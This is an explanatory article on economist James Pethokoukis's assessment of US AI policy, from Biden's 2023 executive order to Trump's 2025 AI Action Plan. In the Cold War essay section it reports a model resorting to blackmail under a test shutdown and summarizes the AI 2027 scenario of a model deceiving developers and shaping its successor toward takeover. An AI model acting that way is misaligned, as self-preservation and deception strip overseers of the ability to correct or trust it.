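# James Pethokoukis on US federal AI policy, from Biden's executive order to Trump's AI Action Plan

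## Who is James Pethokoukis, and by what standard does he judge AI policy?

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy analyst and columnist who has written about US federal policy on artificial intelligence under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. According to Foresight Institute's profile, *James Pethokoukis*, he holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair there, edits the AEIdeas blog and hosts a podcast on political economy. He came to AEI from journalism. Breakthrough Institute's *James Pethokoukis* lists earlier jobs as Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and business editor of US News & World Report. He also contributes to CNBC and writes a newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, about scientific discovery, new technology and the policies that help or hinder them. His book *The Conservative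 Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* came out in 2023, the year of Biden's executive order on AI.

### From new technology to living standards

Pethokoukis judges AI policy by a standard from growth economics, which he summarizes in a New York Post column, *Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation* (2023). Over the long run, living standards depend mostly on output per worker, which depends mostly on technological progress. So a policy that slows technological progress leaves people poorer than they would have been, even if nobody notices at the time.

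Output per worker matters because a country can't keep consuming more than it makes. It can put more people to work, but only up to a point, since baby boomers are retiring and birth rates have fallen. Beyond that point, average income rises only if each worker produces more. Workers produce more when they get more equipment, or when someone finds a better way to use the existing workers and equipment. Economists measure these improvements as total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labor and capital can't explain. In Hachette Book Group's *An Excerpt of Conservative Futurist*, Pethokoukis credits it with two thirds of US productivity growth between 1948 and 1973. He draws an "arrow of prosperity" from innovation to productivity, then to economic growth and higher incomes for everyone.

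Pethokoukis told City Journal that growth in output per worker tends to be fairly steady until a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electrification or the computer, arrives and spreads through many industries. He hopes AI will be another such technology, partly because it could speed up research itself. In a January 2023 post, *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!*, he highlighted an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson that deep learning could raise US productivity growth from a historical 1.2 percent a year to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent, if other fields of research use it the way computer vision has.

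This is why he counts delay as a cost. "Tech progress delayed is tech progress denied," he wrote in the Post column. If a rule delays by five years a technology that would eventually raise incomes by 10 percent, people lose about half a year's income in total. The rule may also prevent an accident, and that benefit could well be bigger. But legislators have the accident in mind when they write the rule, while the lost income never shows up in any statistic because nobody can observe the economy that would have existed. The loss is larger if the delayed technology would have helped people invent others.

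### Up Wing and Down Wing

In a 2022 newsletter essay, *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, Pethokoukis argues that the most important divide in American life is between what he calls Up Wing and Down Wing. People and policies are Up Wing if they favor technological progress and fast growth, despite the pain that change sometimes causes, and Down Wing if they resist progress and growth. He says a typical Down Winger thinks one person's gain is another's loss, expects growth to enrich a few billionaires and damage the environment, and can't picture the jobs that will replace the ones robots take.

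Pethokoukis borrowed the term "Up Wing" from Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a 1970s futurist and early transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). His role model is Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist who turned to forecasting and in 1976 predicted an age of material abundance.

The labels are loaded. Someone who wants an AI company to test a model before releasing it may strongly favor growth, and "Down Wing" describes that person poorly. The book's definition is a bit more precise, and it at least describes a policy position one can argue about. As The Daily Economy's *Building the Future the Past Promised* quotes it, Down Wing thinking avoids the risks of innovation unless people already understand the possible threats.

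Under the precautionary approach, governments restrict a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe. Pethokoukis prefers the proactionary approach, which lets a technology advance and deals with harms as they appear. The term comes from the transhumanist writer Max More, whose *The Proactionary Principle* drew on a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute and started from the value of people's freedom to innovate. In his book, Pethokoukis stresses that people should still face the problems new technology causes and look for solutions.

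In practice, the difference is mostly about who has to prove what. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst whom Pethokoukis cites on AI, describes it in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) as a choice of legal default, with many hybrids in between. Under a precautionary default, the developer of a chatbot that gives medical advice keeps it off the market until a regulator is satisfied. Under a proactionary default, the developer releases it, and a regulator or court steps in if it hurts patients. Releasing the product first makes sense when someone will notice the harm early and can repair it, but much less sense when the first serious harm might be permanent. Much of the argument about advanced AI is over which kind of harm to expect.

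### The Great Downshift in numbers

Pethokoukis's main evidence that slow progress is expensive is the slowdown in US productivity growth that began about 1973. He calls it the Great Downshift, and in a TIME essay he ranked it alongside the Great Depression as an economic disaster. He wrote in the Post column that without it, Americans would be "as much as 50% richer today."

Over the 50 years from 1973 to 2023, the claim works out to roughly 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, since the 50th root of 1.5 is about 1.008. Almost nobody would notice the difference in a single year, but it becomes very large over a working life.

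Other versions of the calculation give totals larger than 50 percent. In the January 2023 post, Pethokoukis quotes Jason Furman, an economist in the Obama White House, who said incomes would have been 58 percent higher if productivity had kept growing from 1973 to 2013 at the pace of the previous 25 years. According to James B. Meigs's review for the Washington Examiner, *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* (2023), the book's figures are higher still, with an economy almost twice as large and a median household income of $125,000 instead of $70,000. Furman's percentage and the book's household figure both imply a little under 1.2 points of extra growth a year, so they differ mainly in how long that growth compounds.

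It also fits the productivity data he cites. Output per worker grew by nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter century after the Second World War. The economists Robert J. Gordon and Hassan Sayed put later growth at 1.5 percent for 1973–95, 3.3 percent in the dot-com years and 1.4 percent for 2005–19, an average of about 1.9 percent, or roughly one point below the postwar rate.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the postwar pace could have continued, which is much less certain. If those 25 years were unusual because firms were finally getting the full benefit of inventions like electricity and the combustion engine, growth would have slowed anyway. The household income figures also assume that everyone shares the gains. Furman acknowledged that his extra $30,000 for the median household depends on a proportional split. He added that middle-class incomes would have nearly doubled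 if inequality and labor force participation had not worsened too, so slower productivity growth explains only part of what went wrong for ordinary households.

Economists don't agree on why growth slowed. Pethokoukis lists several possible causes: the early 1970s oil shock, dwindling gains from older inventions, the weaker effect of computers so far, regulation hostile to growth, too little adventurous research, and a general aversion to risk. He quotes the Congressional Budget Office, which found no consensus in 2013, and the economic historian Brad DeLong, who still called the slowdown a mystery in 2022. In *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast*, Pethokoukis told the journalist Ezra Klein that the slowdown was one of the great remaining conundrums for economists.

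The book nonetheless emphasizes the causes Americans could have avoided. Meigs's review describes a chapter on "what we did to ourselves," which covers the surge of regulation from about 1970. Its main examples are the retreat from nuclear power and the National Environmental Policy Act, whose impact statements were meant to be 10 pages long and now generally exceed 500.

A purely American explanation is harder to defend because almost all other high-income countries also slowed down after 1973, many of them more severely, as Foreign Affairs' *Productivity Is Everything* points out. Klein raised a related objection in the same interview, asking why other countries took the same path if these laws were just dumb mistakes. Perhaps similar laws did similar damage everywhere, but a shared cause like the exhaustion of older inventions fits the pattern at least as well. If policy explains a quarter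 of the American gap, Americans would be about 11 percent richer without those policies, rather than 50 percent. That is still enough money to justify counting the cost of delay, but it is a weaker reason to assume that any given rule is bad.

### A test that crosses party lines

Pethokoukis writes from a conservative institute, but his test isn't partisan. In his 2022 essay, he names the liberal columnist Ezra Klein and the center-left journalist Derek Thompson among the people pushing politics in an Up Wing direction, along with the investor Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk. He counts Social Security and the Marshall Plan among the country's Up Wing achievements, and he complains that Up Wingers are "stuck in both Down Wing parties."

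He has applied this standard to a Democratic administration. In *Up Wing/Down Wing #25*, a digest of the week's news from 16 November 2024, he listed the Biden administration's plan to triple US nuclear capacity under "Up Wing Things." The plan would add 200 gigawatts by 2050, including 35 gigawatts by 2035, partly to meet demand from AI. He had praised the administration's pro-nuclear stance nearly two years earlier. The digest is limited evidence, since the entry is short and he mentions in it that Trump also supported the plan. Still, he credited the White House whose AI order he had attacked a year before.

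Pethokoukis wants to double all forms of research and development in the American economy, and Meigs, otherwise an admirer, finds him too fond of big, federally funded, Apollo-style projects. His standard is therefore not simply a preference for small government. He also argues with the right. In *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), he replied to an essay by the political theorist Gregory Conti in *Compact*, a postliberal magazine, and rejected the idea that conservatives should oppose advances in AI.

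### What the standard leaves open

A small chance of an enormous disaster is the hardest thing to fit into a growth standard. Suppose fast AI development would make everyone 50 percent richer but might also kill everyone. A person who cared only about expected income would accept any risk of extinction below one in three, because two thirds of 1.5 is 1. Hardly anyone would make that trade, because extra money matters less the more one has, and extinction takes away everything. Weighing growth against survival therefore requires some principle beyond output per worker.

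In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Pethokoukis summarized the answer fairly in his newsletter post *AI acceleration* (2025): people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The exception is AI that lengthens lives, since longer life directly offsets a risk of death. In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025), he discussed a more severe result from Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. They calculate that if people are as risk-averse as research finds, the acceptable chance of extinction from advanced AI is below one in 100,000. Even if people are considerably less risk-averse than that, a rational society would give up over 90 percent of its consumption to avoid the danger.

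Pethokoukis replies that these conclusions rest on assumptions about risk and future value that no one can prove. That seems right, but the same objection applies just as much to the decision to go ahead. He argues more convincingly that AI might help with pandemics, asteroids and other existing threats, though one would then need to compare the risk AI removes with the risk it adds. He also quotes Andreessen's view that software has no goals and so will never decide to kill anyone. That would remove the dilemma if it were certain, but Pethokoukis doesn't treat it as certain. He supports some extra spending on safety research, has suggested a federal "moonshot" on AI safety, and by July 2025, in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, was worrying about superintelligence himself.

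His more ambitious answer is that speed itself can be safe. He takes it from a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and the economist Philip Trammell. They argue that faster progress shortens the time a society spends in dangerous phases, and that richer societies spend more on safety. Pethokoukis illustrates this with ten steps of AI development that take either five years or twenty. If each year in a risky phase carries a 1 percent risk, the faster pace cuts the total risk from about 18 percent to 5 percent. If each new step carries a 1 percent risk instead, the total is just under 10 percent at either speed, and hurrying could raise it by leaving less time for safety work. The argument is therefore strong for dangers that persist until better technology removes them, but weak for dangers that the new technology itself brings.

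Growth also can't settle disputes in which people want different things, such as those over surveillance, AI-generated pornography or extreme life extension. *Accelerating to Where?*, a critical review of the book in The New Atlantis, objects that Pethokoukis leaves politics out and asks what he would do about each of these issues.

AI may even make productivity a less useful measure. In *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK* (2025), Pethokoukis considers an economy where artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every productive task and output grows with computing power instead of the number of people. Output per worker could then soar but be a poor guide to what workers earn, and whether productivity raised ordinary incomes would depend on who owns the machines or on what governments redistribute.

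That worry is distant for now, because the gains have barely arrived. In November 2026, in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis accepted a Fed paper's conclusion that AI had so far played little or no part in the recent upturn in US productivity growth. He expects that to change, but two weeks later, in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, he was still advising patience. When he judges an AI policy by its effect on growth, he is relying on a forecast of AI's benefits, much as people worried about catastrophe rely on a forecast of its risks.

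### The federal actions he judged

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day back in office.
- **11 February 2025:** Vice President JD Vance presents the new administration's approach at the AI summit in Paris.
- **23 July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
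- **By 8 May 2026:** The White House is moving towards prior approval for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, on the account in Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, an index of his newsletter.

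## Why did he oppose Biden's 2023 executive order?

Pethokoukis thinks the United States has more to fear from losing its lead in AI than from the catastrophes some researchers warn about. In May 2024, he wrote approvingly in *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI* that many politicians were starting to agree. He described the start of the debate, with its calls to pause AI development, as a time of "full panic."

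Pethokoukis's New York Post column against the Biden order came out on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed it. The Federal Register didn't print the text until 1 November, so he had little time with the full order, if he had it at all. Thierer also had little time. His criticism for the R Street Institute, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, came out the same day with a note that it relied on breaking news. It quotes a sentence about safety tests that doesn't appear in the order's section on reporting. Some of the early objections therefore look different when compared with the final text.

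### What the order required

The order fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023), and most of them assign work to federal agencies. The main duty for private companies, in section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving the people supervising it.

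These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people look for a system's flaws by trying to make it behave dangerously.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

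Section 4.2 of the order didn't require a license, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a release. If a company found that its model could help someone design a pathogen, it had to report the result and describe its safeguards, but it could still sell the model. So Thierer went too far when he told a House subcommittee that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent." That phrase describes the precautionary approach, but Section 4.2 only required disclosure. He has a better case against the order's statement of principles, which called for ways to reduce the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use."

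Other sections called for guidance on testing, labeling AI-generated content and using AI in the workplace. The order also included measures an Up Winger would normally support. It directed agencies to speed up visas for AI experts, open a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power, and train 500 new researchers by 2025. It also called for the Energy Department to provide AI tools to streamline permitting and environmental reviews, which is one of Pethokoukis's favorite causes.

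### If China had built ChatGPT

In the Thierer interview, Pethokoukis imagined that Tencent or Alibaba had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it was two or three years ahead of the Americans. He thinks the shock would have been "bigger than Sputnik," and that Washington would have stopped talking about job losses and *The Terminator* and started asking who was to blame for the defeat. Thierer had already used the Sputnik line in his testimony and credited Pethokoukis with it. The testimony also cites *What's Really at Stake If We Get AI Regulation Wrong*, a newsletter essay Pethokoukis published on the day of the order, to support the point that the country shouldn't "shoot itself in the foot" at the start of a technological race.

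The thought experiment is a good challenge to people who take American leadership for granted and so may be too relaxed about rules that could weaken it. But it only shows that Americans would have different worries if China were ahead. A model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whichever country built it.

The Sputnik comparison also supports part of the order, since someone who cared only about beating China could want two of its measures. If AI matters as much as Sputnik did, the government has good reason to ask companies whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the best American models, as it did under section 4.2. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

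Thierer complained that worst-case scenarios from "dystopian science fiction" were driving the debate. That fairly describes some of the rhetoric in 2023, but not the order's reporting section. Only one of the order's three examples of dangerous abilities, deceiving human supervisors, resembles science fiction. The other two, weapons and hacking, worried governments long before chatbots. On jobs, the order mostly called for reports and voluntary practices for employers, and its section on workers did not stop companies from automating tasks.

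Pethokoukis also told Thierer that he saw a "big positive" in Congress's inability to pass anything, because while legislators argued, the technology would improve and people would find more uses for it, making the downsides of bad regulation more obvious. In AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the policy researcher Bronwyn Howell, the interviewer (apparently Pethokoukis) worries that a very strict approach could become the default. Howell agrees that early constraints could stop good developments.

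This is a reasonable argument for waiting, and it follows from his proactionary approach. But waiting is only useful if someone learns something while they wait. Most people can see for themselves whether a chatbot helps them write code, but not whether an unreleased model did well in a company's biological weapons tests. For someone who wants to deal with harms as they appear, requiring companies to report such results is one of the least restrictive ways to find out that a harm is coming.

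### From guidance to rules

Thierer's strongest objection was that agencies might gradually turn the AI Risk Management Framework into a "back-door regulatory regime" without a vote in Congress. He did not object to the framework itself, a set of voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with industry. In R Street Institute's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry*, he predicted that much AI regulation would happen "off the books," through pressure and threats.

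The order's text supports him on this more than its defenders tended to admit, since the stated plan for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, was to turn guidance into rules. The Homeland Security Department had 180 days to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for that infrastructure. Within another 240 days, officials were to develop and take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof." Even if the guidelines had been finished on schedule, the second deadline would have fallen in late December 2024, about four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

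The order set out a similar plan for companies that make synthetic DNA. It first called for a framework to "encourage" them to screen their customers and orders. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require the scientists they funded to buy only from suppliers who followed it. Thierer had warned that the government could use its purchasing power to regulate indirectly, and here it planned to use its grants that way. The requirement may still have been justified, because a scientist who orders DNA loses little if the supplier checks for dangerous sequences, and missing one could start an epidemic.

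His warning about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is less convincing. Thierer called the order a "green light" for the commission to expand into AI, and said its chair, Lina Khan, had "radicalized" it. But the order couldn't give the FTC, an independent agency, any new authority. It only "encouraged" the commission to consider using powers it already had, though that could make an eager regulator more confident.

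The order's use of the Defense Production Act is a harder case. Thierer said the order flipped "on its head" a law meant to encourage production, and noted that twenty state attorneys general had also objected. Mehra (2025) gives the fuller legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center. Presidents had used the act to get more of something the country needed, such as minerals, ventilators or vaccines, but requiring AI companies to disclose their tests doesn't obviously increase the supply of anything.

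Commerce replied in its proposed reporting rule, published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The act lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The department argued that it couldn't judge this without knowing which advanced models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. That seems enough to justify an occasional survey, and Mehra accepts that the act's information clause was a plausible basis for the disclosure duty. The clause is a weaker basis for a permanent system of safety reports, which looks like something Congress should have created.

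### Would the rules have protected big companies?

Another common objection was that hastily written rules favor dominant companies. Suppose complying with a rule costs $1 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 20 percent. Large companies may even welcome such a rule, and Thierer accused OpenAI of using the regulatory debate to hurt its competitors.

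Several critics feared the order would work this way. In *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, Abbott (2023) argued that the order threatened to impose excessive costs and weaken competition. According to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), a group of academics, investors and start-up heads sent the administration an open letter with similar worries on 3 November 2023. They did not oppose all regulation and offered to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI.

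This objection doesn't apply well to the reporting duty. As Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* points out, a broad definition of risky models could have burdened small organizations whose models were harmless, and the computing threshold was one way to avoid that. Almost any company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also afford to file a report. For models whose weights anyone can download, the order called only for a public consultation and a report. It also directed agencies to promote competition and help small businesses use AI.

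The threshold might have covered more developers over time as computing got cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, projected that the number of models above any given threshold would grow at an accelerating rate. The order required Commerce to update its criteria regularly, but nothing guaranteed that the department would raise the threshold. The argument that the order favored incumbents is also stronger for guidance on hiring, health care or lending, where a small company might need a lawyer to work out what several agencies expected of it.

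### Existing law and the Clinton precedent

Thierer wanted to rely on existing laws instead. Civil rights law covers a biased hiring program, and consumer protection law covers a fraudulent one, whether or not the program uses AI. He wanted Congress to find the gaps in these laws before passing new ones, and to regulate what AI systems do rather than how companies build them.

Much of the order reflected the same view. It stated that using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations," and it directed the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws. The two sides disagreed mainly about harms that a court can't repair afterwards, such as an epidemic, and section 4.2 was mostly about those.

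Thierer cited the 1990s as evidence that restraint works. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which left the internet largely to private companies. Congress had already protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, and in 1998 it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Thierer told the subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were now American, and that it was hard to name one from Europe.

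The comparison is fair as a warning that early restrictions can do economic harm, but it is weaker as proof that light regulation built the industry. Thierer also credits skilled immigrants, global investors, universities and research facilities, and Europe differed from the United States in more than its internet rules. AI also carries a risk beyond the fraud that customers of online stores faced in 1998, because it could help someone make a weapon.

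### What happened before the revocation

Commerce met its first deadline. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning models of this kind. In September it proposed ongoing quarterly reporting. A company that no longer met the criteria would still have had to file seven quarterly reports, over nearly two years, confirming that nothing had changed.

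AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed that system as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and Trump revoked the order two months later. So the survey was mandatory, but the quarterly reports hadn't begun.

Probably no model in use when Biden signed the order exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model to pass 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The first above 10²⁶ in Epoch's data was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The duty also applied to companies that were only planning such models, so Commerce could send its survey a year earlier.

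There is little sign that any of this slowed AI. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and American developers had built over half of the known large-scale models. Nobody knows how many models there would have been without the order, but there is very little reason to think that one survey and an unfinished rule, over less than fifteen months, caused a large loss. The critics' better argument is about what the order might have become in a second Democratic term.

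### Defenders, and colleagues with mixed feelings

Some of the order's defenders thought it was already the restrained option. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a roundup of responses, quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who was pleasantly surprised that the White House had kept a computing threshold. Hammond wrote that many people would prefer to regulate only how AI is used, but that a threshold "*is* the light-touch approach" because it singles out the few laboratories that might need special oversight and leaves everyone else alone. Commerce officials defended the later reporting rule on national security grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it would help the government understand the "capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems.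 In a post for the law firm Foley the day after the signing, the writer was struck by "just how little there is there" and thought the order was still far from actual regulation.

Opinion of the order varied at Pethokoukis's own institute, AEI. AEI's *The Biden AI Executive Order* (2023), a blog post from the same week as his column, raises the same concern about sluggish productivity and warns of a "tsunami" of heavy-handed regulation. But it says that most of the provisions on workers and training make sense, and it especially praises the ones on immigration and on building AI skills in federal agencies. Its main criticism of the worker provisions is that the government's labor data are too poor to show within 180 days which jobs AI will displace. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also published on AEI's site, calls the order "a decidedly mixed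 bag." It objects to the use of the Defense Production Act but credits the White House with avoiding the most aggressive proposals.

Pethokoukis's own proposal is the federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety. He seems to disagree with Thierer on this, who in their interview dismissed a Senate group's plan for $30 billion in AI spending as "high-tech pork." A moonshot would have gone further than Biden could on his own. The order told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. Only Congress can appropriate the money for a program on the scale of Apollo.

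Even with more research, the reporting requirement would still have been necessary. The program's scientists would need to know how the largest models behave before release, and most of that information belongs to the companies that build them. The government could pay for access or rely on voluntary agreements, but if a company refused, the government would need a reporting requirement like the one in section 4.2.

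## What did he make of Trump's reversal and the AI Action Plan?

Donald Trump had campaigned on revoking the Biden order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) notes that this undid the government's new arrangements for testing frontier models and its instructions to federal agencies to adopt AI. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a private project to invest up to $500 billion in data centers and the energy to run them. He promised to use an emergency declaration to speed up the permits, according to Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025). On 23 January he signed a short replacement order, which told agencies to review their earlier work on AI (CFR, *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*). Its goal was to "sustain and enhance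 America's global AI dominance," as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), and it gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, calling instead for power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although it merely acknowledged a need for cooperation on governing AI, according to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). But European leaders were already moving in Vance's direction. Ursula von der Leyen, president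 of the European Commission, vowed to "cut red tape," and President Emmanuel Macron of France also wanted lighter rules, according to Tech Brew (2025). Soon afterwards the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, as *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports.

### What he wanted before the plan came out

Pethokoukis doesn't seem to have published a freely available reaction to the revocation or the summit. The titles on AEI's *Productivity growth* page from those weeks are about growth and AI forecasts. His views are much clearer in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025), published on 23 May, two months before the AI Action Plan.

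He wrote the essay after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which he found impressive and "a little bit unnerving." In tests, the model resorted to blackmail when it faced a fictional shutdown. This reminded him of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In it, the most advanced model of late 2027 deceives its developers and secretly starts shaping its successor to be like itself. A committee of officials and company representatives then has to decide whether to stop. Machines eventually replace people if the committee carries on, but people keep control if it slows down.

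Vance had read it too. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which Pethokoukis quotes, he took a more anxious position than he had in Paris, saying he was worried about AI destroying cybersecurity. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Pethokoukis opposed any "preemptive pause of indeterminate length." He thought the decision in *AI 2027* might come in two years, in ten, or not until the next century. In the meantime, he wanted federal rules to override differing state laws, and faster permits for data centers and nuclear reactors. He accepted regulation of particular uses of AI, for example to prevent fraud or discrimination, but not limits on how companies train their models. He knew of no proven way to make sure an agent smarter than people does what its developers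 intend, so he supported public funding for alignment research. He also wanted Washington to start talking to China about AGI right away.

### What he liked in the plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Pethokoukis reviewed it the same day in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*.

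Pethokoukis credited the plan with being honest about its purpose, keeping America ahead of its rivals. He agreed with its rejection of comprehensive regulation, and wrote that nobody should govern an industrial revolution with "compliance checklists nicked from the social-media wars." He wanted policy to be "proactionary rather than precautionary."

The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) mostly fits this description. It directs the White House budget office to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. On state laws, it offers much less than the federal override he had asked for in May. Agencies with discretionary AI funding are to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. States may still pass "prudent" laws that don't unduly restrict innovation, so a company that operates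 in all 50 states would still have to follow 50 sets of rules. The passage doesn't define "prudent", so a state legislature would have to guess which of its laws might cost it a grant.

The permitting section is closer to what he wanted. It would exempt more data centers, chip factories and energy projects from full review under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law he blames for much self-inflicted delay, and would simplify rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. It also promotes nuclear fission, fusion and enhanced geothermal energy. By his growth standard, this is probably the best part of the plan. A data center that waits three years for power adds nothing to output per worker during that time, and the country gains little from the delay unless the review prevents real damage.

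He also praised the plan's support for federal research. It recommends automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely, large scientific datasets, and long-term agreements with research organizations that each focus on one problem. But it provides no money, which only Congress can appropriate. The plan assigns many of these tasks to the National Science Foundation, whose budget the White House had asked Congress that spring to cut by more than half. Pethokoukis, who wants the country to double its research spending, was too generous when he wrote that the plan "ramps up" federal research on foundational models.

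The plan argues for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because start-ups can adapt them freely, hospitals and agencies can run them without sending sensitive data to another company, and academics can study them. Developers would still decide whether to publish their weights. The plan also recommends a better financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that a small laboratory could buy a month of computing without signing a long-term contract. The plan's reasons for wanting open models are good, and such models should help smaller companies compete. But they fit awkwardly with a promise to deal with harms as they emerge. If a company discovers that its model helps people make weapons, it can change a chatbot it runs itself that afternoon, but it can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

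He described the part of the plan that covers exports to allies as "geopolitical realism" and compared it with Cold War technology diplomacy. The United States would share American AI with friendly countries and encourage them to follow American standards, which would limit Chinese influence. This view follows from his thought experiment about a Chinese ChatGPT. The plan also recommends gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects and testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But it doesn't propose the talks with Beijing that he had called urgent in his Cold War essay in May, and his review doesn't mention them either.

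He didn't discuss the plan's passage on slow adoption, which bears directly on growth. According to the plan, this is often the main obstacle, particularly in large organizations and in sectors such as health care, rather than a shortage of good models. The causes it lists include complex regulation, which he would expect, but also distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." A hospital that can't tell whether a diagnostic system is reliable may sensibly refuse to buy it. In that case a good testing standard would raise productivity, so someone who cares mainly about growth should want one.

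### Consumer protection and bias

Pethokoukis expected critics to object that the plan lacked strong consumer protections and safeguards against biased algorithms. He replied briefly that existing law might handle these problems better than new AI rules "that could hobble American companies," and added that this at least seemed to be the White House's view. His defense is cautious, and it isn't entirely clear how much of it is his own opinion, though it matches what he wrote in May about regulating particular uses.

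The argument works only if someone enforces the existing law. For consumer protection that is mainly the Federal Trade Commission, and the plan recommends reviewing every investigation the commission began under the previous administration for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation." The review would also cover finished cases, including consent decrees, in which a company settles by agreeing to change its behavior. Where appropriate, the government would try to modify these decisions or set them aside. Some of the cases may have been bad, but it is hard to tell consumers that existing law protects them well enough to make new rules unnecessary while looking for ways to enforce it less.

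The plan also intervenes more on bias than his summary suggests. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Federal agencies would buy large language models only from companies that keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias." The government would have to decide what counts as objective, and a company that sells to both the government and the public may not want to maintain two versions of its model. Thierer had warned that Biden's officials could use purchasing power to regulate indirectly. This provision does so openly, but Pethokoukis didn't mention it.

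### The missing plan for superintelligence

His main complaint was that the plan is "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. He thought its focus on competition and near-term innovation might be enough for today's models, but he worried that it left the country vulnerable to machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He wanted people to discuss that risk, whose probability he described as "Likely not zero right?" He pointed to a paper on deterrence and to work by RAND as examples of what a fuller policy might contain.

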